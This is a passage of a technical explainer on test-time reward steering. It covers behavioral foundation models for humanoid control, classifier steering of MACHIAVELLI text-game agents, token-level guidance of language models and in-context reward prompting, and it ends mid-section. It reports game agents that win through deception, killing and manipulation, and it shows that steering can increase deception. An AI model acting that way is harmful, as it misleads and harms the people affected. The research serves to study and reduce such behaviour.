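The forward-backward method replaces the transformer with an average. It relies on the fact that anyone who knows how often each state will come up after an action can work out the action's value for any reward function:

future reward = sum over all states s′ of (expected visits to s′) × r(s′)

Visits further in the future count for less. The method learns two networks whose outputs multiply to give the visits:

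expected visits to s′ ≈ [F(s, a, z) · B(s′)] × (share of s′ in the stored data)

B(s′) describes a state as a destination. F(s, a, z) describes where action a leads from state s if the policy keeps following the prompt z. Substituting this into the sum gives

future reward ≈ F(s, a, z) · z, where z = average of r(s′) B(s′) over the stored states

The user's reward function appears only in z. The policy picks the action with the highest F · z, and its training covers many values of z without using any reward from a user. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proved that if the two networks match the true visits exactly for every prompt, the z computed from any reward gives the best policy for that reward.

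Suppose there are three stored states, and B describes each with two numbers.

| Stored state | B | Reward for speed | Reward for a slow walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Slow walk | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fast walk | (0, 3) | 1 | 0 |

The prompt for speed is

z = ⅓ · [0 · (3, 0) + 0.5 · (1.5, 1.5) + 1 · (0, 3)] = (0.25, 1.25)

Let F be (2, 8) for pushing off and (8, 2) for planting the feet. (In a real system, F would also change with z.) The two actions are then worth

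push off: 2 · 0.25 + 8 · 1.25 = 10.5

plant the feet: 8 · 0.25 + 2 · 1.25 = 4.5

so the controller pushes off. Multiplying out the visits gives the same answer: pushing off leads to 2 visits to standing, 5 to slow walking and 8 to fast walking, which earn 5 · 0.5 + 8 · 1 = 10.5. If the user rewards standing instead, z becomes (1, 0), the values become 2 and 8, and the same network plants its feet.

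The reward for a slow walk gives z = (0.5, 0.5), and both actions are then worth exactly 5. In this B, a slow walk lies halfway between standing and a fast walk, so no prompt can favour it over both. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) states that, in general, the reward must be close to a weighted sum of the features the network has learned. Real systems use a few hundred features instead of two, so they can express many more rewards.

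Training is also circular, because F depends on the policy and the policy depends on F. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a simpler version that learns F from the recorded next actions and derives the prompted policy from F.

### Meta Motivo: 45 rewards for a simulated body

Meta Motivo applies the method to a simulated human body with 69 control inputs. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) found that the plain forward-backward method barely learned to stand up, because random variation in its movements seldom led to anything useful. They added 29 hours of motion-capture recordings and a network trained to distinguish the controller's movements from the recorded human ones. The controller is trained both to earn reward and to produce movements that the network classifies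 as human.

At test time they gave it 45 reward functions, each paying between 0 and 1 per step, for tasks such as walking sideways, raising one hand, crawling and doing a handstand. For comparison, they trained a separate policy from scratch on each reward with TD3, a standard algorithm, and kept the best of five runs. Meta Motivo earned 61 per cent as much reward on average. A later version with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million reached 72 per cent. The smaller model's results varied greatly by type of task:

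| Type of reward | Share of the specialist's score |
|---|---|
| Standing | 89% |
| Walking and running upright | 87% |
| Sitting, lying and other ground poses | 71% |
| Moving with the body held low | 67% |
| Raising the arms | 57% |
| Crawling | 48% |
| Rotating | 40% |
| Jumping | 38% |
| Handstand | 16% |

The controller does best on everyday movements. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that it performs poorly on tasks far from the motion-capture data, including movement on the ground. Some results also depended heavily on the training run. For example, raising both hands to medium height scored 87 on average, with a standard deviation of 98 across five runs.

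Human raters saw a smaller gap between Meta Motivo and the specialists. Fifty people watched videos of Meta Motivo and TD3 and judged that the two succeeded about equally often on the reward tasks. They found Meta Motivo more natural in 83 per cent of comparisons and TD3 in 4 per cent. Most of these reward functions don't specify a style of movement, so the style comes from the motion-capture data used in training. This helps users who want a human-like character, but their reward function doesn't control that style.

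Meta Motivo took about 10 seconds to switch to a new reward, including 7 seconds to compute the reward for stored states. A planner with access to the true simulator earned about 18 per cent more reward but needed at least half an hour for each 10-second episode.

### BFM-Zero: the same prompt on a physical robot

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They trained in simulation, randomly varying the robot's mass, friction and sensor noise and occasionally pushing it. They also added fixed training penalties for reaching joint limits, slipping and similar faults. Removing these penalties hardly changed the simulated scores but made the real robot highly unstable, so its stability depends partly on penalties that a prompt can't change.

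Li and colleagues scored BFM-Zero on 24 reward functions in simulation, where an episode could earn at most 500 points. The version for the real robot averaged 222, compared with 299 for an idealised version that had full information and no random variation. They didn't train a separate policy for each reward, so these scores don't show how close BFM-Zero comes to a policy trained for a single reward.

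On the physical robot, the team tried rewards for walking and turning at set speeds, for raising the wrists to a given height, and for sitting, crouching or walking low. Adding two rewards made it walk backwards with its arms raised. The robot carried out these requests without retraining, but the team assessed its behavior only by observation and reported no reward scores from the hardware.

The program computes z beforehand by evaluating the reward function on simulated states, where quantities such as pelvis height are known exactly. The robot receives only this vector, so it doesn't need to measure its own reward. But this also leaves the policy with no reward signal for detecting when it is failing, whereas Decision Transformer updates its target after every step.

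### Which parts are sequence models

None of these controllers is a sequence model in the sense of the earlier sections. Functional Reward Encoding uses a transformer, but only to encode an unordered set of examples. Its policy is a feed-forward network that takes the current state and z as input. Meta Motivo uses only feed-forward networks. BFM-Zero's policy also takes the last four steps as input, but it is a feed-forward network that processes them as one block of numbers.

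The cases are still informative about sequence models, because a transformer policy that takes a reward function as input would have the same requirements. Whatever its size, it would need a way to represent the function from samples, training on many different functions, and a training method that finds good actions for each one.

Tirinzoni and colleagues tested two methods that generate whole stretches of movement and use the reward to guide or choose among them. Diffuser, which generates movement from noise, scored 85 points per task, compared with Meta Motivo's 152, and took about five hours per episode. H-GAP, which uses a transformer, reached only 5 per cent of the specialists' score on a set of standing and walking tasks. The team couldn't train the transformer to sufficient accuracy, so this result reflects the difficulty of training on such data more than any limit of sequence models.

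### Rewards that depend on history or on the action

The prompt formula assigns one reward to each state, so it can't express a reward that depends on how the robot got there. In the coin game, square 1 gives 2 points when the counter arrives and none while it waits there. If a user gave square 1 a reward of 2, the controller's estimates would count the coin again for every move spent there. Adding a marker to the state to show whether the coin is gone would fix this, but the marker has to be there during training too. BFM-Zero's four steps of history don't solve the problem, because B receives only the current state.

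Frans and colleagues had a related problem with their walking robots, whose rewards depended on speed and posture that the recorded observations didn't include directly, so they added those quantities to the encoder's input. Meta Motivo's test rewards included a penalty for forceful actions, which its prompt can't convey because B takes only states. The specialist policies could respond to that penalty, while Meta Motivo relied on its training to avoid jerky movements.

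### Too few samples, or the wrong ones

If only 1 per cent of states earn a reward, a random sample of 32 misses all of them 72 per cent of the time (0.99³² ≈ 0.72). The prompt then describes a task with no reward. Frans and colleagues avoided this for goal-reaching tasks by always including the goal in the sample, which requires knowing where the reward is.

Meta Motivo uses 100,000 stored states and BFM-Zero uses 400,000, but a large sample doesn't guarantee a good policy. When BFM-Zero was given a reward for standing still, some samples produced very poor policies. States from motion capture gave better prompts for ordinary walking, while states from the controller's own practice worked better for crouching and turning on the spot.

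The plain average also gives too much weight to unimportant states. Meta Motivo's designers got better results by multiplying each state's contribution by e^(10r), so that a state with a reward of 1 counts about 300 times as much as one with a reward of 0.5, instead of twice as much. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains why this kind of weighting may help. The usual method fits the reward as closely as possible across all states, which can leave large errors at the few high-reward states that a good policy should seek out.

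A better prompt may therefore exist even when the formula gives a bad one. Li and colleagues tested a version of BFM-Zero whose prompts had 1,024 numbers instead of 256. It did poorly at walking sideways and backwards, but it matched or beat the smaller versions after they searched for better prompts by trial and error in simulation. They used a similar search when they strapped 4 kilograms to the real robot's torso. The robot lost its balance on one leg within 5 seconds with the original prompt, but balanced for more than 15 seconds with the improved prompt and the same network weights.

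These methods assume that someone can compute the reward for stored states. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) considers a reward that the controller can discover only by acting. Its method tries one prompt after another, observes the rewards, and gradually shifts from exploring to using the prompts that earn the highest rewards. This removes the need for labelled states but brings back trial and error, which may be risky for a robot that can fall over.

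## Scoring each step with a separate model: text games and language models

A controller like BFM-Zero can follow a new reward function only because its training prepared it for many others. A second model can steer an ordinary policy without that preparation by scoring its possible actions at each step. A formula then shifts the policy's probabilities towards the high-scoring actions, while its weights stay fixed. In most of the cases below, the second model learned to score actions from human annotations or preference labels, so these methods still depend on human judgements but apply them at test time instead of training the policy on them.

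### The exponential rule

The usual formula is

new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(score(a) / β)

where π(a | s) is the policy's own probability for action a in state s, and a smaller β means stronger steering. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the scores are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The weights are

0.8 · e⁰ = 0.8

0.2 · e² ≈ 1.48

so the second action's share rises from 20 per cent to 1.48 / 2.28, or about 65 per cent. With β = 5 it would rise only to 23 per cent, and with β = 0.1 to almost 100.

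If every action gets the same score, the policy stays the same for any β. An action with zero probability under the original policy keeps zero probability, however high its score.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for complete answers from a language model. The formula is the exact solution to the preference-training objective in the first section, with the same β, so in principle reweighting a fixed model and training it on the same reward produce the same distribution over answers. The formula is difficult to apply one step at a time.

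### Text games with annotated harms

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, tests step-by-step steering on agents that had learned to win games by ruthless means. The games come from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, which has 134 text games and more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene the player picks one of several actions. In one example from the paper, the player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck or take his supplies and leave him alive. The annotations give the first action 1 for killing and 1 for physical harm, and the second 0 for killing and 0.3 for physical harm.

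The annotations cover game points and three kinds of undesirable behaviour: ethical violations, power and disutility. Ethical violations include deception, stealing and killing, and the paper uses the ten most common types. Power measures the player's physical, economic and social influence, and their effect on others' well-being. Disutility counts the scenes in which the player makes other characters worse off.

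Each agent is a Q-learning network, not a sequence model, trained on a single game for 50,000 steps. It takes the current scene and a possible action, and estimates the points that will follow. A softmax then turns the estimates into probabilities, with P(a) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). The steering method needs only action probabilities, so it would also work with a sequence model.

To score the actions, Mujtaba and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model, into a separate classifier for each attribute. Each classifier takes a scene and an action and predicts whether the attribute is present. The researchers trained the classifiers on games outside the test set, dropped examples the annotators disagreed on, and used equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

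The classifiers averaged 88.8 per cent accuracy and caught 89.6 per cent of true cases. But many of their flags were false alarms because true cases are rare. Judging by the published scores, only about 11 per cent of the actions flagged as killing were killing, and only about 1 per cent of those flagged as unfair were unfair. These errors matter less than the percentages suggest because the method compares the actions within a scene, so a false alarm on every action cancels out.

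### Averaging instead of multiplying

The paper combines the two models by a weighted average, which behaves quite differently from the exponential rule:

new P(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

P_classifier is a softmax over the classifier's negated outputs, so the least harmful action gets the highest probability. With α = 0 the classifier has no effect, and with α = 1 it alone determines the action probabilities.

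If the agent gives a harmful action a probability of 0.8, the classifier gives it almost none, and α = 0.5, the new probability is about 0.4. Averaging can remove at most a fraction α of an action's probability, whereas the exponential rule can push it as close to zero as the user likes.

The average also changes the agent's behavior in scenes where no option involves deception. Even a perfect deception classifier rates all the options in such a scene the same, so P_classifier is uniform. With α = 0.5, the agent then picks at random half of the time, whereas the exponential rule would not have changed its choice.

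### Less harm and far fewer points

Mujtaba and colleagues tested the method on ten games. In the results below, points are a percentage of the total available, and a harm score of 100 is the average for random play. Each single-harm row comes from agents steered against that harm, while the totals are averages over agents steered against different harms. The retrained agent was penalized during training for actions that another set of classifiers labeled harmful.

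| | Original agent | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 29.7 | 19.2 | 15.6 | 11.9 | 27.7 |
| All violations | 162 | 106 | 100 | 95 | 106 |
| All power | 164 | 103 | 96 | 88 | 106 |
| Deception | 142 | 92 | 79 | 65 | 98 |
| Killing | 162 | 104 | 101 | 50 | 102 |
| Manipulation | 167 | 99 | 84 | 76 | 105 |
| Stealing | 134 | 103 | 93 | 71 | 105 |
| Unfairness | 172 | 116 | 100 | 90 | 121 |

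Every kind of harm fell, but the agents also scored far fewer points. At α = 1 they did no better than random play, which earns 12.0 points. At α = 0.2 they committed about as many violations as the retrained agent but scored 8.5 fewer points.

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their steering method beats retraining on ethical behaviour. That conclusion is fair for a user who wants to suppress one particular harm and doesn't mind losing the game. But at a given level of play, the retrained agent clearly commits fewer violations overall. It was penalised during training, so it could look for harmless ways to earn points, while the steered agent has only the strategies it learned without a penalty.

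The advantage of steering is convenience. Retraining takes several hours for each agent and game. With steering, the same classifiers work on all ten games, and the user can change α at any time.

Mujtaba and colleagues also steered the original agents *towards* each harm, and the results cast some doubt on how much of the improvement comes from the classifiers. With α = 0.2, the deception score fell from 142 to 92 in agents steered against deception, but it also fell to 111 in agents steered towards it. Steering towards deception therefore produced about 60 per cent of the drop that steering against it did. Total violations also fell, from 162 to 108, in agents steered towards harm. The likeliest explanation is that mixing in another distribution makes play more random, and random play scores 100 by definition. At α = 0.8 the direction clearly matters, with deception scores of 159 for agents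 steered towards deception and 71 for those steered against it.

The original agents' averages are also unreliable. Their average deception score of 142 has a standard deviation of 139 across the ten games, so a few games probably account for much of that average. The reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant.

The method works just as well for a user with bad intentions. When the researchers steered the retrained agent towards deception with α = 0.8, its deception score rose from 98 to 162, higher than that of the agent trained without a penalty. Steering against one harm can also encourage another, because in many scenes the alternative to violence is a lie. Across the steered agents, killing and deception were negatively correlated.

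Better classifiers would help only up to a point. An agent that chose actions using the true annotations still had a deception score of 34 and a killing score of 30, partly because some scenes offer no harmless option. This agent earned 13.1 points.

### Why a score for an answer is not a score for a word

In MACHIAVELLI, the annotations already belong to single actions. For language models, people usually compare complete answers, but the model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Steering each token requires knowing what the finished answer is likely to be worth. The exact rule is

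new π(v | text so far) ∝ π(v | text so far) · average of exp(r / β)

where v is a possible next token, r is the reward for the finished answer, and the average covers every way the original model might continue after v.

Suppose half of the continuations after token A have a reward of 1 and half have 0, while every continuation after token B has a reward of 0.5. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is (e² + 1) / 2 ≈ 4.2 for A and e¹ ≈ 2.7 for B, so A gets the larger boost although the average rewards are equal. This is sensible here because the steered model also chooses the later tokens, whereas luck decided the ending in the gambling game of an earlier section. After A, the steered model will reach the good ending 88 per cent of the time.

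But nobody can calculate that average. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are already about a billion two-token continuations, so practical methods approximate the average.

ARGS, an early method, applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that this has no firm basis, because a reward model trained on complete answers can give incomplete ones any score. It could fit the preference data perfectly and still score every unfinished answer zero. Guided decoding would then have no effect until the last token.

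Rashid and colleagues instead trained a reward model on partial answers, assuming that each part of the preferred answer was better than the corresponding part of the rejected one. This gives meaningful scores, but the assumption can fail because a bad answer can begin well. Another method, Transfer-Q, generates a short continuation for each of ten candidate tokens and scores the continuations, which is slow.

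### GenARM: a language model as the scorer

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, solve the problem by building the reward out of token scores from the start. Their scorer is itself a language model. If ρ is the probability it gives to each token, the reward for an answer is

r = log ρ(token 1) + log ρ(token 2) + … + log ρ(last token)

It trains on pairs of complete answers with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, so no one has to label individual tokens.

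Since exp(log ρ / β) equals ρ^(1/β), the exponential rule for the next token becomes

new π(v) ∝ π(v) · ρ(v)^(1/β)

If a story has reached "He decided to", the base model might give "smile", "steal" and "wait" probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, while the scorer gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. With β = 1, multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.18, 0.03 and 0.12, which normalise to about 55, 9 and 36 per cent. Generating each token takes one pass through each model.

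Xu and colleagues prove that a reward that has to be a log probability can still express any set of preferences that an ordinary reward model can. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves the preferences unchanged, and the right number turns the scores into log probabilities. The proof concerns complete answers, but GenARM rescales the probabilities at every token, so its answers generally don't follow the exact distribution. Chittepu and colleagues point out that all token-level methods have this limitation.

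### Results and cost

Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and used the same preference data, so they differed mainly in whether they used that data to steer the model at test time or to fine-tune it. GPT-4 judged the answers to 300 prompts.

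| Comparison | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM against DPO | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |
| GenARM against ARGS | 65.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| GenARM against Transfer-Q | 66.2% | 5.9% | 27.9% |
| ARGS against DPO | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% |

GenARM's lead over DPO is only about nine prompts, so the two are effectively tied. ARGS lost badly to both. In a separate test with longer answers, ARGS produced gibberish at its normal strength, as one might expect from a reward model that never saw unfinished text in training.

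GenARM took 7.3 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with 7.7 for ARGS and 131 for Transfer-Q. Training the scorer took about 3.4 hours, 4 per cent longer than training an ordinary reward model. But when the scorer is as large as the base model, GenARM needs roughly twice as much computation per token as a model fine-tuned with DPO, which runs without a scorer.

The scorer adds proportionally less computation when the base model is larger. Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter scorer to guide a 70-billion-parameter model. When they compared the results with answers from a small reference model, guidance closed more than 70 per cent of the gap between the untuned large model and one fine-tuned with DPO. With GPT-4's answers as the reference, it closed 50 to 60 per cent.

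A user can also combine scorers. Xu and colleagues trained one on helpfulness labels and another on harmlessness labels, and gave each its own exponent in the formula. Changing the exponents shifts the balance between the two goals without retraining either scorer. This worked about as well as a method that trains a new language model for each balance.

### Objections to token scores

*LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) objects that GenARM has to spread a single preference over all the tokens of an answer. Only the total score matters in training, so a neutral word such as "and" can get a high score just because it appeared in a preferred answer. The paper also argues that a small scorer limits a large model. This follows from the formula when steering is very strong, because ρ^(1/β) then overwhelms the base model's probabilities. At moderate strength both models contribute, as the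 70-billion-parameter result suggests.

Their own method finds the important tokens by prompting one model to be helpful and then unhelpful. A token whose probability barely changes gets a score of zero. For the rest, human preference labels determine whether the score is positive or negative. A smaller model trained on these scores then guides the large one. With GPT-4o as the judge and ties counted as half a win, the method's win rate was 62 per cent against GenARM and 61 per cent against DPO.

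Chittepu and colleagues got much worse results from other token-level methods. They tested ARGS, CD-Q and the method of Rashid and colleagues on models with 3 billion parameters. According to the reward model they used for evaluation, all three gave less helpful but also less harmful answers than the unguided model. Picking the best of several finished answers did better, and fine-tuning did best. CD-Q was the strongest of the three, probably because its scorer learns to predict the reward of the finished answer from the unfinished text. The study did not include GenARM.

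The same paper offers a way to set the steering strength without guesswork. It scores answers by

reward − λ · harm

where two models trained on human labels supply the reward and the harm. The user chooses an acceptable average level of harm, and a search over a small set of prompts finds the λ that just meets it. This works in theory for whole answers. For token-level steering it is only a reasonable starting value.

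### REAR: scores from the model itself

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, which appeared at the ICML conference, do without a separate scorer. The user states a preference in words, and the program compares how probable the model finds an answer with and without that statement:

score = log p₁ + (λ − 1) · (log p₁ − log p₀)

Here p₁ is the answer's probability given the question and the preference, and p₀ is its probability given the question alone. Robot policies with an advantage label use a similar comparison for guidance. REAR uses the comparison to rank complete or partial answers, not to adjust each token's probability.

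Suppose a student who dislikes games asks for enjoyable ways to study maths. A suggestion to turn study into a game has a log probability of −40 with the preference and −38 without it. A suggestion to form a study group has −42 and −50. With λ = 20, the paper's default, the scores are

game: −40 + 19 · (−2) = −78

study group: −42 + 19 · 8 = 110

The study group wins although it is slightly less probable, because the stated preference made it much more likely than before.

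On a test of following explicitly stated preferences, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.0 without REAR. Using REAR to choose among 16 answers raised this to 74.1, and a tree search that applied the REAR score line by line reached 77.7. Gains on two other benchmarks were small, for example from 75.3 to 76.8 on one with detailed individual instructions. Generating the 16 answers takes most of the computation, and each answer needs one extra pass through the model to find p₀.

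REAR is an exception among these methods because it needs no new preference labels. It still relies on a model already trained to follow instructions, and that training normally uses preference labels.

The score can also amplify a preference only if that preference already affects the model's probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues inserted 100 turns of conversation between the preference and the question, the unaided model's score fell to 4.0, and the tree search raised it only to 7.2.

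## Language models that improve by reading their own past scores

The scorers in the previous section change a language model's probabilities from outside or rank its finished answers. Scores can also steer a model through its prompt alone. A program adds the model's earlier attempts and their scores to the prompt, and the model uses them to generate its next attempt. Researchers call this *in-context reinforcement learning* because only the context (the model's input) changes, not the weights.

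A target return is also an input, but the policy can respond to it only with behaviour that its training data linked to that number. Suppose the coin game changes so that a player who never leaves square 0 gets 10 points. A policy with a target of 9 will keep walking right, because that earned 9 points in its training data. A model that receives a list of its own attempts with their new scores could discover that staying on square 0 earns points, though it will probably waste a few episodes first.

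### Imitating a learner instead of a player

The idea goes back to Algorithm Distillation. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer on *learning histories*. Each history records everything an agent did while an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trained it on one task, from its first random moves to competent play. The transformer learns to predict the recorded actions by minimising

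−Σ log P(action at step t | all earlier observations, actions and rewards, current observation)

The training is plain imitation, as in Decision Transformer, but without a target return. The main change is that the context covers several episodes. Over that many episodes, the recorded agent improves, so a network that predicts its actions well has to infer how good the agent is now and what a slightly better player would do next. At test time, the context fills with the network's own attempts, and the network continues the pattern of improvement.

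In one test, Dark Room, the player moves around a 9-by-9 grid with an invisible goal and earns a point for every step spent there. Episodes last 20 steps and the goal stays put between them, so a good learner searches first and later walks straight to it. The network learned to do this without changing its weights. A harder version has an invisible key and an invisible door, which gives 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. The network trained on fewer than 2,000 of them and still came close to the best possible score on mostly new ones.

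When Laskin and colleagues trained the same network only on expert episodes, without the learning histories, it failed to improve in most settings. An expert walks straight to the goal, so its recordings contain no searching to imitate. The network also needed a context of two to four episodes to learn almost as well as possible.

A network trained to imitate a learning algorithm can learn faster than the algorithm itself. The researchers kept only every tenth episode from one set of the algorithm's histories, and the network trained on them learned to improve in larger jumps than the algorithm did. The algorithm still reached slightly higher final scores.

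*N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that collecting this data can take thousands of separate training runs, and that the ability to learn from context is unstable and can fade as training continues.

### When the recordings are poor

Algorithm Distillation needs training histories in which an agent becomes good at the task. If all the histories come from mediocre policies, imitating them produces a mediocre policy. Several groups have added value estimates to avoid this problem.

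*Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained one transformer to output both actions and estimates of future reward. The model imitates recorded actions with the same advantage weighting as the AWR policy in the robot experiments. On data with no good episodes, the full method beat the best recorded return, but two versions that only imitated never did. On new tasks in which a four-legged robot had to infer from its rewards which way to run, the method scored 600 after training on mediocre data, compared with 184 for Algorithm Distillation.

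*In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also weights actions by estimated advantage and reports better results than plain imitation. But in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, this method beat Algorithm Distillation on only one of three tasks with mediocre data, so the weighting alone doesn't guarantee better results.

*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer by Q-learning instead of imitation. The transformer learns to estimate the value of each action from the history so far, and at test time the program takes the action with the highest estimate. The paper's guarantee depends on how well the recordings cover the relevant situations and actions, not on how well the recorded player scored. Cutting that coverage to a quarter doubles the statistical part of the error bound.

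Deleting bad episodes can backfire. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of tasks that change over time, recommends keeping the moments that reveal when old experience is no longer valid, even though they often look like failures.

### The same loop with an ordinary language model

*Reward Is Enough* tests whether language models can learn from their own scores without any such training. The loop, which its designers call ICRL prompting, works like this:

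1. The model receives a task description and writes an attempt.
2. A scorer gives the attempt a number, or one number for each step.
3. The program adds the attempt and its score to the prompt, with the label "Reward".
4. It adds an instruction and asks for another attempt.

The *explore* instruction is to write a response completely different from all previous ones, and the *exploit* instruction is to use the earlier attempts to earn a higher reward. One version of the method alternates between them, and another gives the model both and lets it choose. The model gets no explanation of what was wrong with its earlier attempts, which is the main difference from Self-Refine, where the model critiques its answer and revises it, and from Reflexion, where it writes notes on its failures for the next attempt.

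The Game of 24 shows how much a few numbers can convey. The player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, using each once. One of the paper's examples starts from 4, 9, 10 and 13:

| Step | Numbers left | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | 3 |
| 19 − 13 = 6 | 4, 6 | 3 |
| 6 + 4 = 10 | 10 | 0 |

A reward of 3 means that 24 is certainly still reachable, and 0 means that it is impossible. The rewards show that the mistake is in the last step, where multiplying 6 by 4 solves the puzzle. In this experiment GPT-4.1 produced both the attempts and the rewards. To establish that 4 and 6 can still make 24, it presumably had to compute 4 × 6 = 24, so some of the solving happens during the scoring.

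### Results, and where each reward came from

| Task | Model | Source of the reward | ICRL prompting | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4.1 | The same model | 90% | 49% (best of many samples) |
| ScienceWorld | GPT-4.1 mini | The environment | 88 points | 83 points (Self-Refine) |
| AIME | Qwen3-32B | Separate verifier model | 46.7% | 43.3% (Self-Refine) |
| HMMT | Qwen3-32B | Separate verifier model | 33.3% | 23.3% (Reflexion) |
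| AIME | Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | Separate verifier model | 80.0% | 83.3% (Self-Refine) |
| HMMT | Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | Separate verifier model | 60.0% | 60.0% (Reflexion) |

In the 90 per cent figure, a puzzle counts as solved if any of 50 attempts was right. The best-of-many baseline was scored the same way, with a program picking out any correct answer, but it did not receive the step-by-step rewards, which required extra calls to the model. When the model chose for itself whether to explore or exploit, the figure was 84 per cent.

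ScienceWorld is a text game about school science experiments, with up to 100 points for completing subgoals. The table gives the best score so far, averaged over 30 tasks. The game's rules determined the reward, so the model did not grade itself.

The creative writing task required GPT-4.1 to produce four coherent paragraphs, each ending with a prescribed sentence. The model scored its own coherence from 1 to 10 against a fixed reference paragraph. A separate automatic judge preferred ICRL prompting to Reflexion in 59 per cent of cases, to Self-Refine in 86 per cent and to the best of 50 samples in 94 per cent. Self-Refine's coherence scores were at first similar to those of ICRL prompting, but over a further 50 attempts they levelled off and then declined.

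AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions for strong secondary-school students. The losing margin on AIME is one question in 30. With Phi-4, a smaller model, ICRL prompting only tied with Reflexion on both competitions and lost narrowly to Self-Refine at creative writing. The verifier used for mathematics appears to compare each attempt with the reference answer. A user with a new problem has no reference answer, so the gains in mathematics show that a model can benefit from accurate scores, but not that such scores will be available.

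### Learning from reward or searching with its help?

Ablation experiments tested which parts of the method drive the gains. Setting all rewards to zero lowered performance, as did keeping only the last three attempts in the prompt. Telling the model only to explore also clearly lowered performance, while always exploiting worked about as well as the full method. These results were published as curves without exact figures.

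None of these tests isolates the effect of the reward. The explore-only version also left the scores out, so it changed two things at once. Setting every score to zero marks good attempts as failures, which may make the model less likely to build on them.

In one test, GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had to reproduce their abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, the share of the real abstract's wording that appears in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent samples reached 0.44, Self-Refine 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46. ICRL prompting kept improving over many rounds and reached 0.59 within 200. The model could not have memorised these abstracts, so the scores probably gave it information about them. However, the reward was also the final measure, and recall doesn't penalise extra words, so longer abstracts that include more guesses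 would score higher without being better.

This process could also fairly be called search. Somebody who guesses, checks the score and keeps the changes that helped is both searching and learning which guesses work. It is more useful to ask whether the model's next attempt depends on the scores, or whether the model would improve just as much by rereading its old attempts without the scores.

In one logged ScienceWorld example, the first two moves of an attempt earned 69 points, and the next attempt began with the same two moves. The repetition could be a response to the reward or plain copying.

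### Flipping the rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested this by changing the rewards in the prompt. They ran a similar loop on ScienceWorld and on two sets of programming problems, where the reward was the share of unit tests passed. The prompts showed true rewards, random rewards, no rewards, or flipped rewards that made the worst attempt look like the best. With Qwen-3.5-9B, all four versions improved well beyond independent sampling, and by similar amounts. Flipped rewards did slightly worse than true ones on the programming problems.

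They also measured how often the model repeated one of the ten attempts in its prompt. The table shows the rates for the worst and best attempts.

| Prompt | Worst attempt repeated | Best attempt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Same, with this attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

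The rewards affect the model in the right direction, but even a correctly labelled failure is more than three times as likely to reappear as when the model never saw it. The largest effect of a reward on the probability the model gives to an attempt was about 14 per cent of the effect of including the worst attempt in the prompt. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt had a much larger effect and raised its repetition rate from 3.0 to 13.2 per cent.

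Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model is mostly imitating. Scrambled copies of past attempts helped about as much as intact ones, as long as they came from the right task. Similarly, earlier studies found that wrong labels in a prompt's worked examples often do surprisingly little harm.

The result is a serious problem for the claim that a language model runs a reinforcement-learning algorithm on its prompt, but it is weaker evidence that rewards don't matter. With 40 tasks per benchmark, the comparison between true and missing rewards on one programming set was compatible with anything from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 13. In a further test on six models, only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem counted as sensitive to reward, but the rule counted ties as insensitive, including problems that every version solved equally well. The models were small or mid-range.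 Flipping the labels also hurt performance more when the prompt used the words "success" or "failure" instead of numbers.

The two papers may disagree less than their titles suggest. A model can often judge a program's quality from its text, so a pass rate adds little. When the model guesses at an abstract it has never seen, though, the score is its only information about how close it came. The step-by-step rewards in the Game of 24 also give much more information than one number per attempt. Flipping the rewards for GPT-4.1 on that game would be a good test of this explanation, but neither paper does this.

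### How attention could use a score

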